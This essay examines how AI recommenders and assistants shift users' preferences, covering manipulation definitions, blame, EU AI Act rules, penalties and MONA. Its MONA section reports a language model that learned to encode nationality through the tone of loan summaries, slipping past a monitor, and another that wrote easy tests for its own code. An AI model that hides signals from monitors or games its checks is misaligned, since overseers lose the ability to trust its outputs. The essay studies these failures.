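For up to three sessions, only the clickbait headline beats the ordinary one. Over four sessions, both the clickbait and habit-forming headlines beat it, and from five sessions on, only the habit-forming headline does. No horizon therefore discourages both. If the habit were worth only 0.01 per session, the habit-forming headline wouldn't beat the ordinary one until seven sessions, and a horizon of five or six would avoid both problems. To find such a horizon, the company would need to know at which horizons each harmful behavior is rewarded, and the answer could differ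 between users. Carroll and colleagues also conclude that changing the horizon isn't guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

The remedy also works only if the reward reflects the harm, and the reward doesn't always reflect influence. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a ranking assigned in advance, and rank them again. When the AI fitted its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. The recommendation and the evidence were the same in both cases.

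The people who received these arguments said they felt more influenced. But they did not rate the AI detectably differently on any of seven evaluations, including trust, the quality of its replies and willingness to use it again. The experiment covered a single session, used instructions rather than training to determine how the AI argued, and measured a momentary change in a decision. Even so, if the effect recurred in every session, a reward based on these evaluations might not reflect it, however many sessions the episode covered.

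## Intention, manipulation and responsibility

A feed that makes its readers anxious harms them equally whether or not training rewarded the anxiety. But people usually judge harm partly by how it came about. They would judge a driver who hit a pedestrian on purpose differently from one who did so while looking at a phone. The absence of an incentive might therefore affect whether a change in users' preferences counts as manipulation and who is responsible for it.

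### Four axes of manipulation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares definitions of manipulation along four axes. The table applies them to the one-click feed from earlier, in which alarming headlines get more clicks than calm ones and leave readers more anxious the following week.

| Axis | Question | The one-click feed |
|---|---|---|
| **Incentives** | Does influencing the person raise the reward in training? | No |
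| **Intent** | Does the system act as if it were planning around the influence? | Apparently not |
| **Covertness** | How unaware is the person of the system's attempt to change them? | Readers are unaware of the effect, but there may be no attempt |
| **Harm** | Does the influence leave the person worse off? | Possibly |

Carroll and colleagues treat an incentive as neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, so a shift in preferences may or may not be manipulation when the system had no incentive to cause it. A system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance, and a system with an incentive may never learn to act on it.

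On intent, the paper contrasts incidental manipulation, such as manipulation by chance, with a systematic pattern that serves some further outcome. The alarming headlines fit neither description, because the feed selects them systematically but does so to get clicks, not to make readers anxious.

Manipulation is covert, whereas people who are persuaded or coerced know about the influence and differ in whether they agree to it. An incidental shift in preferences can be better hidden than a deliberate one, since even the company may not know about it. But the definition of manipulation refers to what the system is attempting to change, and a side effect involves no such attempt.

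Harm depends on how the reader would otherwise have fared, which brings back the problem of choosing a baseline.

Whether the feed manipulates its readers therefore depends on the definition of manipulation, and researchers haven't agreed on one. Some have proposed counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. By that definition, a program that chooses mathematics exercises to make students more confident would be manipulative and the feed would not, which seems backwards.

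### What a system intends

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an exact test for intention and illustrates it with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one man. A person who pulls the lever would have done so even if the man were going to survive, so she doesn't intend his death. In another version, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man. If it were going to hit him whatever she did, she would have no reason to pull the lever, so she intends the trolley to hit him.

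The test assumes an agent that chooses the action a with the highest expected utility. To find out whether it intends to affect a variable X, we fix X at X_a, the value it has under a, and compare a with the alternatives again. The agent intends the effect if some alternative a′ is now at least as good:

E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a′) with X = X_a]

When several variables are involved, the test uses the smallest set that makes this true, which excludes effects that did not influence the choice.

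We can apply the test to a feed by using its training reward as the utility. If the reader were going to be anxious next week whichever headline she saw, the alarming one would still get more clicks, so the one-click feed doesn't intend her anxiety. The two-day feed shows football today, which scores 0.7. If the reader were going to become keener on football anyway, showing astronomy today would score more, 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so the two-day feed does intend the change in her tastes.

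Intention in this sense is narrower than incentive. In case 2 of the twenty-session example, the planner gained clicks from the growth in the user's taste for topic A, but it would have shown A even if her taste were going to grow anyway. The shift was incentivized but not intended, so showing that a system doesn't intend a shift doesn't rule out that training rewarded it.

A side effect can be foreseen even though it isn't intended. In the trolley problem, the person who pulls the lever knows that the man on the side track will die. A feed that predicts only the next click makes no estimate of the user's anxiety next week, so any effect on that anxiety is neither intended nor foreseen by the system.

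The result also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose the analyst uses one variable for both the fear that makes a reader click and the anxiety she feels a week later. If we fix that variable at its higher value, the calm headline gets as many clicks as the alarming one, so the feed counts as intending the anxiety. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same ambiguity in the second trolley case, where the person at the lever intends the man's death if the model doesn't distinguish the death from the collision. They think such a model is suitable if she can't imagine one without the other. For the feed, the choice depends on whether a headline can frighten a reader into clicking without leaving her anxious later.

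Even with the right variables, applying the test requires knowing the system's utility function and its model of the world. Carroll and colleagues point out that these are often inaccessible in systems such as language models. The training reward is only a stand-in for the utility function.

### Recklessness about the means

The philosopher Marcia Baron doesn't think manipulation requires an intention to manipulate. As Carroll and colleagues summarize her view, a person can manipulate others without being aware of any such intention, as long as he intends some aim and is reckless about how he achieves it. For example, a salesman may want to make a sale and not care whether he informs his customers or frightens them. If he frightens them, he can't defend himself by saying he would have been equally happy to inform them.

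This seems to describe the one-click feed rather well, because its objective rewards a click however the feed gets it. But Baron was writing about people, and recklessness usually means disregarding a risk. A feed that doesn't estimate the risk can't disregard it in the way a person can.

Her view also concerns the means to an aim, and much preference drift doesn't come from objectionable means. Frightening a reader into clicking is at least a questionable way to get a click, but the football feed only offered honest headlines about a sport the reader liked. Recklessness about the means therefore applies more easily to frightening the reader than to the football feed.

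### The company that keeps the objective

The company that trains the feed can foresee the drift in users' preferences, even though the feed itself may be unable to predict it. Carroll and colleagues stress that describing an AI system's intent does not relieve its designers of responsibility for making it safe.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blame separately from intention. Let δ be how much more likely a bad outcome is under the chosen action than under some alternative, and let c be the extra cost of that alternative. The degree of blame relative to the alternative is

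δ × (N − c)/N

where N is larger than any of the costs and determines how much they matter. The overall degree of blame is the highest value for any available alternative. A company therefore can't reduce its blame by comparing its feed with an even worse one.

Suppose 8% of readers develop lasting anxiety under the current objective, while 3% would under an alternative that costs the company a fifth of N. The degree of blame is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. But the formula uses the probabilities from before the action, so if the company reasonably believed that both objectives were equally safe, δ was zero and so was the blame. Once the company learns of the difference from its own research, keeping the same objective carries a blame of 0.04, even though the feed still has no incentive to make anyone anxious.

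The company can't avoid blame by refusing to do the research. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a doctor who honestly believes that a drug is safe because he was too lazy to read the warnings sent to him. They judge him by the probabilities he should have assigned. A company that collects years of data on its readers and never checks what happens to those readers is in a similar position.

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The core of the argument for it is that the company chose the objective, knows or ought to know about the drift, and could reduce it without undue burden. If the company knows the risk is serious and continues anyway, recklessness may be the better word. For example, OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o despite objections from its own staff.

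One reply is that every medium, including newspapers, radio stations and libraries, influences what people come to enjoy, and their owners know it. If knowingly changing people's preferences were negligent, running a newspaper would be negligent too. Carroll and colleagues note that almost any AI system in contact with people will influence them, and that many systems are useful because of it.

The reply answers the claim that influence is wrong in itself, but not the narrower charge that a company knew of a serious harm and had an affordable way to reduce it. An editor whose choices barely affect the chance of harm has a small δ, and one who could prevent the harm only by closing the newspaper faces a very high cost. A feed company may also be able to detect harm that an editor can't, because it records how each reader responds. The charge's weaker premise is that there is a serious harm,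 because evidence of lasting harm is often limited, as the experiments on politics, advice and skill showed. Without that evidence, nobody can say how large δ is.

A company might also argue that its readers would have become just as anxious using a competitor's feed. The formula supports this defense, since δ is then close to zero. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the same problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. No fisherman can save the stock alone, so each one's blame is low. Together they could have saved it, so their blame as a single agent is close to 1, but how to divide it among them remains an open question. A rule that binds all companies competing for the same clicks may therefore work better than blaming each one separately.

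Under the same definitions, an agent can be blamed for a harm it didn't intend, but it earns praise only for good outcomes it did intend. The film service whose suggestion unintentionally led a viewer to love Korean cinema would get no credit for it.

### What EU law prohibits

Legal systems differ on whether manipulation requires intent. According to Carroll and colleagues, US law requires it in financial markets, but UK law doesn't. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act doesn't require it either, since it covers certain techniques that have "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people.

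This wording was still in force in early December 2026. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the July 2026 amendment left the wording unchanged and added bans on non-consensual AI-generated intimate images and on child sexual abuse material. Those bans took effect on December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

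The Commission explained how it reads the ban on manipulation in guidelines adopted in February 2025. They are not binding, as Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, points out. According to the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
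2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behavior materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision people would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link from the technique to the behavior and from the behavior to the harm.

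The words "or the effect" mean that the third condition doesn't require intent. The Commission's example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If some users can be expected to follow this advice and suffer serious harm, and the provider hasn't taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even if the provider meant well.

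The word "purposefully" in the second condition is a larger obstacle. The Commission reads it broadly enough to include a system that learned manipulation from its training data or by gaming human feedback, even if no one intended it. But it makes an exception for manipulative behavior that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. A company therefore can't rely only on the absence of an incentive.

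It is also unclear whether "incidental" here covers systematic side effects. The guidelines cite the 2023 paper by Carroll and colleagues, which gives random chance as its example of incidental manipulation. If a feed shows millions of people alarming headlines because they get clicks, any resulting anxiety isn't due to chance, but the feed isn't optimized to cause it either.

### Whether slow preference change could qualify

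Some parts of the guidelines suggest that slow changes could fall under the ban. The Commission writes that psychological harm may build up over time without being immediately apparent, and that the ban can apply before a technique's effects appear. Its account of impaired decisions includes the formation of opinions and beliefs. One of its examples is a companionship app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behavior, with possible harms including suicidal behavior.

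The text of the Act is less favorable, because it protects behavior and decisions but doesn't mention preferences. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023) criticized this omission in an earlier draft. They argued that a system could escape the law by changing someone's preferences now and causing harmful behavior much later. They proposed also banning the purposeful and material distortion of preferences, but the final Act still refers only to behavior.

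A year later, the football reader clicks on football because she enjoys it, and she understands what she is choosing. It is hard to identify a decision that the feed prevented her from making in an informed way, and harder to show significant harm. The Commission also counts personalized recommendations as lawful persuasion when they rely on transparent algorithms, users' preferences and user controls. It wants the bans interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

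Ordinary narrowing of tastes is therefore very unlikely to break this rule. The case would be stronger if a chatbot's users gradually came to depend on it and suffered serious psychological harm, and the company could have foreseen this but did little to prevent it. Even then, an authority would have to identify a manipulative technique and connect it to the harm.

Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Unlike Article 5(1)(a), it doesn't require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's examples include a game that uses personalized, unpredictable rewards to keep children playing compulsively. Loneliness doesn't count as one of these vulnerabilities, although exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

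The Digital Services Act may suit gradual drift on the largest platforms better. It requires these platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from the design of their services, including recommender systems. A regulator can ask how a company has examined those risks without first proving that the feed manipulated a particular reader.

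## Putting a price on the side effect

A company that wants its feed to stop changing readers' tastes could add a penalty for those changes to the training objective, much as economists often propose charging factories for their smoke. But the feed can avoid the penalty by controlling what readers want.

The company therefore faces a dilemma. If the training objective ignores users' later preferences, the feed has no incentive to change or preserve them, and may change them by accident. Including those preferences in the objective rewards the feed for controlling them, even if only to keep them the same.

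### One reader and three objectives

Suppose a visit to an observatory raises a reader's chance of clicking on an ordinary astronomy article from 25% to 45%. The feed can then show her an ordinary article that leaves her interest in astronomy unchanged, a dull one that reduces it, or an excellent one that increases it further. After recording the click, the company measures her interest and reduces the feed's reward by the distance between that interest and a baseline.

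| Article | Chance of a click | Taste afterward | Score with no price | Score if the baseline is her original taste (0.25) | Score if the baseline is inaction (0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| **Dreary** | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| **Superb** | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Each objective leads the feed to show a different article. With no penalty, it shows the superb one. With her original taste as the baseline, it shows the dreary one, which undoes the effect of the observatory. With inaction as the baseline, it leaves that effect alone but withholds the superb article, because reading it would change her. If the penalty were half as large, the feed would show the ordinary article with either baseline, so the company also has to choose the right size for the penalty.

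In a causal influence diagram, a penalty for changing the reader's taste adds an arrow from her later taste to the utility. This completes a directed path from the article through her taste to the utility, so the diagram allows an instrumental control incentive even though the episode is a single session. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* distinguishes an agent that has no intention of affecting something from one that tries to keep it constant. The penalty replaces a feed with no intention of affecting the reader's taste with one that tries to keep it at the baseline.

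### A penalty in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested a penalty in their 2022 simulation. Their objective gave equal weight to engagement as judged by users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had with a random recommender. Content that appeals only to tastes the recommender has created therefore scores lower.

| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
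|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tastes at the time** | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| **Initial tastes** | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| **Tastes under a random recommender** | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The penalty had the largest effect on the long-horizon recommender, whose engagement measured against users' initial tastes rose from almost zero to 6.21. Its engagement measured against their tastes at the time fell by about 30%. Because the researchers trained the penalized recommenders to raise all three scores, the improvement doesn't show that users would have been better off.

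For the myopic recommender, the gap between the first two rows shrank only from 3.72 to 2.59. Users' tastes are already set when it makes each choice, so it can respond to the penalty only by showing content that better suits their old tastes. It gets no credit for how that content will change their tastes. The long-horizon recommender does, which probably explains why the penalty worked better on it, but this credit also rewards it for controlling users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues warn that blindly minimizing the distance from initial preferences would produce a system that actively tries to keep preferences static.

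### A limit on influence

Instead of charging for every change, a company could allow changes up to a limit. Kanwal and Tran propose this under the name *bounded influence*. They compare the user's expected preferences at time t under the system's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t])

where d is a measure of distance. The system may use only policies for which

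Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max for every t

B is a budget for the whole period. It counts how long a shift lasts as well as how large it is, so a shift of 0.1 that lasts twenty sessions uses as much of it as a shift of 0.2 that lasts ten. The formula for δ_max limits how far preferences may be from the baseline at any moment, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. A system could therefore use the whole allowance in its first step. The formula also compares averages, so it would not detect a policy that is equally likely to push a user far to the left or far to the right.

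A strict limit can leave a feed with nothing to show. In case 2 of the twenty-session example, suppose the baseline is a feed that shows nothing and neither taste may rise by more than 0.1. Showing topic A three times raises the user's taste for A by 0.095, and showing topic B twice raises the taste for B by 0.076. Showing either topic once more would exceed the limit, so the feed must stop after five sessions.

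Changes in a reader's preferences carry no penalty until the system reaches the limit. After that, room for further change becomes valuable. If readers lose interest in topics the feed stops showing, a planner could reduce a reader's interest in one topic to make room for a more profitable one. A learner trained on single clicks has no reason to do this if a separate filter enforces the limit by removing headlines that would break it, because the learner gets no credit for what the filter will allow next week.

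Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the baseline and both limits open. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is a poor standard for someone with an addiction, who may need help to change.

### Scoring by initial preferences

A company could also choose not to penalize changes in the user's preferences and score everything by what the user wanted at the start. As Bob's case showed, this can mean that the system keeps showing conspiracy theories to a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Collecting new preferences from time to time may not help, because Bob will say he wants more of the same.

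Their 2024 paper also describes a robot that gains an incentive to keep a person's preferences from changing. The two play a cooking game. The person cares about the team's score but also gets θ points of enjoyment from each onion they deliver and 1 − θ from each plate of soup. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0. The person starts at θ = 0, and the robot scores the whole game by that initial preference.

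At one point the person could easily drop off an onion on the way past, which would help the team. But θ would then rise to 0.5, and the person would start to prefer a plan with more onions and fewer plates. That plan is worse by the original standard, so the robot blocks the person from delivering the onion. Freezing the standard doesn't remove the path from preferences to reward, because the person still acts on the new preference and those actions affect the score. A path-specific objective would remove that path by calculating the score as if θ had followed a baseline.

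Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences, as with Derek, the would-be poet in Parfit's example. The assistant would encourage him no matter how much he came to hate being a poet. Scoring by the preferences he would have had under inaction has the same result, because without encouragement he would have kept his ambition. A one-step objective also makes him a poet, because he still has the ambition when the assistant first encourages him.

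Over a long enough period, an assistant that maximizes the ratings Derek gives at the time would leave his preferences alone. These objectives have the opposite effects on Bob. Maximizing the ratings he gives at the time converts him, while scoring by his initial preferences prevents that, provided he starts in his natural state.

### What every version of the user would accept

Carroll and colleagues therefore consider a rule that doesn't choose between a person's earlier and later selves. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

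EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the total reward that the policy can expect when the user in state θ rates every step. All the versions of the user that the system could bring about must rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. The system then picks a policy from this set that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another.

The rule lets every version of a person veto an action. Over three steps, Bob in his natural state rates inaction at 30 and a single exposure to conspiracy content at −80, so the system leaves him alone. Diana's numbers are the same, so the rule also forbids the trainer from nudging her off the couch. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is conservative, but reply that if no action is good by every standard, designers should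 perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

The rule also becomes stricter as a system becomes more able to change people. If a tutoring program could make a student hate algebra, the rule would let the version of the student who hates it veto the lessons.

A rule that requires unanimous approval can still permit questionable influence. In another example, which the researchers admit is rather implausible, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, because he always falls one unit short of his target. An AI system can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie prefers that he drink two units instead of one, so the rule permits this. But Charlie's own rating of his situation falls from −1 to −5, because he still misses his target and now worries about it. The added worry doesn't affect the comparison, because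 each version rates both options with its own level of worry.

### Approval of actions instead of a price on preferences

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), the overseer bases approval of an action on its predicted long-run effects, without observing what happens. This brings those effects into training without extending the learner's horizon.

In the feed example, alarming headlines get clicks 30% of the time and calm ones 20%. Suppose the reward includes approval from an overseer, who expects alarming headlines to make readers anxious and subtracts 0.12 for each one. Alarming headlines then score 0.18, and training favors the calm ones. The reward for a headline is the same whether or not a particular reader becomes anxious, so the learner has no incentive to control her anxiety. It does have an incentive to influence the overseer's judgment, for example by finding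 headlines that alarm readers but look calm to the overseer. If the reader is herself the overseer and gives her approval after reading, the incentive to flatter her returns.

The Google DeepMind researchers tested the method on problems in which an early action can set up an undeserved reward later. In one, a language model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to signal nationality through the summary's tone. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't catch it. The model trained with MONA received the same rewards at each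 step but didn't learn to do this, because the summary got no credit for the later decision.

In a second experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too easy. With MONA, it earned less reward during training, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The protection works only if approval isn't based on real outcomes. When the researchers based approval of the loan summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model would then make, the model went back to hiding nationality in the summary. They also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, since the overseer won't approve good plans that only the system understands. They don't recommend it for current systems.

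### Drift too small to notice

None of these experiments involved changes in a user's preferences, and incidental drift is a different problem from the ones MONA solved. The loan trick needed two steps that earned reward only together. MONA removes the reward for such plans even if the overseer never suspects them. With incidental drift, each headline gets its own click, so training favors it unless the overseer recognizes the harm and reduces approval enough to outweigh the click.

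A side effect can be too small to notice reliably in one episode and still affect training. Suppose each football headline does lasting damage worth 0.01 clicks, and the overseer's ratings vary randomly by about 0.05. One rating provides almost no evidence of the damage, but with 1,000 ratings of football headlines and 1,000 of other headlines, the random error in the average difference is only about 0.002, so training can pick up the damage. This works only if the overseer rates football headlines slightly lower on average. If the overseer sees each one as just another honest headline about a sport the reader likes, and finds nothing wrong with it, more ratings won't help.

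The usual advice about step size doesn't help here either. *MONA* recommends steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, which makes a bad action easier to spot. But when the drift is slow, smaller steps also make each change smaller and so harder to notice. The overseer needs to judge the whole policy by considering what a year of such headlines would do.

An overseer could learn about the side effect from research. The paper allows approval to draw on prediction markets or entire research projects, as long as it doesn't use the actual outcomes of the learner's actions. A company could run a separate year-long experiment, find that repeated football headlines narrow readers' tastes, and set a fixed penalty for repetition. But if the company kept recalculating the penalty from what happened to the feed's own readers, it would gradually bring outcomes back into the reward.

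### Measures outside the objective

A company can also keep the same objective and restrict what the trained system does. For example, it could reserve every fifth session for the other topic. In case 2 of the twenty-session example, the user would then see A sixteen times and B four times. The gap between her tastes would end at 0.198 instead of 0.357, and expected clicks would fall by 1.15. A fixed rule like this gives a one-click learner no incentive to influence her later tastes, because its reward doesn't depend on them. But the rule doesn't stop her tastes from changing, and someone has to decide which topics should get the reserved sessions.

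A one-click learner also has no incentive to influence whether a user presses a control, such as a button for seeing less football, because it gets no credit for later sessions in which she might press it. A planner trained over many sessions could gain by keeping her from wanting to press it. However the system is trained, controls also work only if the user objects to what has happened. Bob wouldn't use one after his conversion. Alice set hers in advance by asking her assistant to refuse later requests for junk food, but the assistant must still decide whether to hold her to that when she changes her mind.

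Periodic audits are better suited to slow drift than reviews of single sessions because they measure the total change. If a feed shifts a user's taste by 0.001 in each daily session, an overseer judging one session will probably miss it, but the shift adds up to 0.365 over a year. An auditor could detect this by comparing regular users with a randomly chosen group that had received a different feed all year.

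A company can also estimate some effects before release. In a 2022 simulation, Carroll and colleagues trained a model of users on records from earlier recommenders and used it to predict how a new one would change users' tastes. The model correctly ranked a penalized recommender above an unpenalized one, but it gave the unpenalized recommender a combined score of 7.17 on the three measures of engagement, when the true score was 3.36. An auditor relying on the model would have chosen the right recommender but badly underestimated the problem with the other.

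Whether an audit leaves the system indifferent to readers' later tastes depends on how the company uses the results. If engineers use them to redesign the feed or add a fixed rule, the learner's reward still doesn't depend on those tastes. But adding the audit score to the reward makes it depend on them again. Automatically keeping whichever version passes would create an outer loop, though a weak one if the audits are yearly.

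*MONA* compares training against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Similarly, if the company selects feeds often enough using an audit that measures only readers' interest in news topics, it could end up with feeds that don't change those interests but make readers more anxious.
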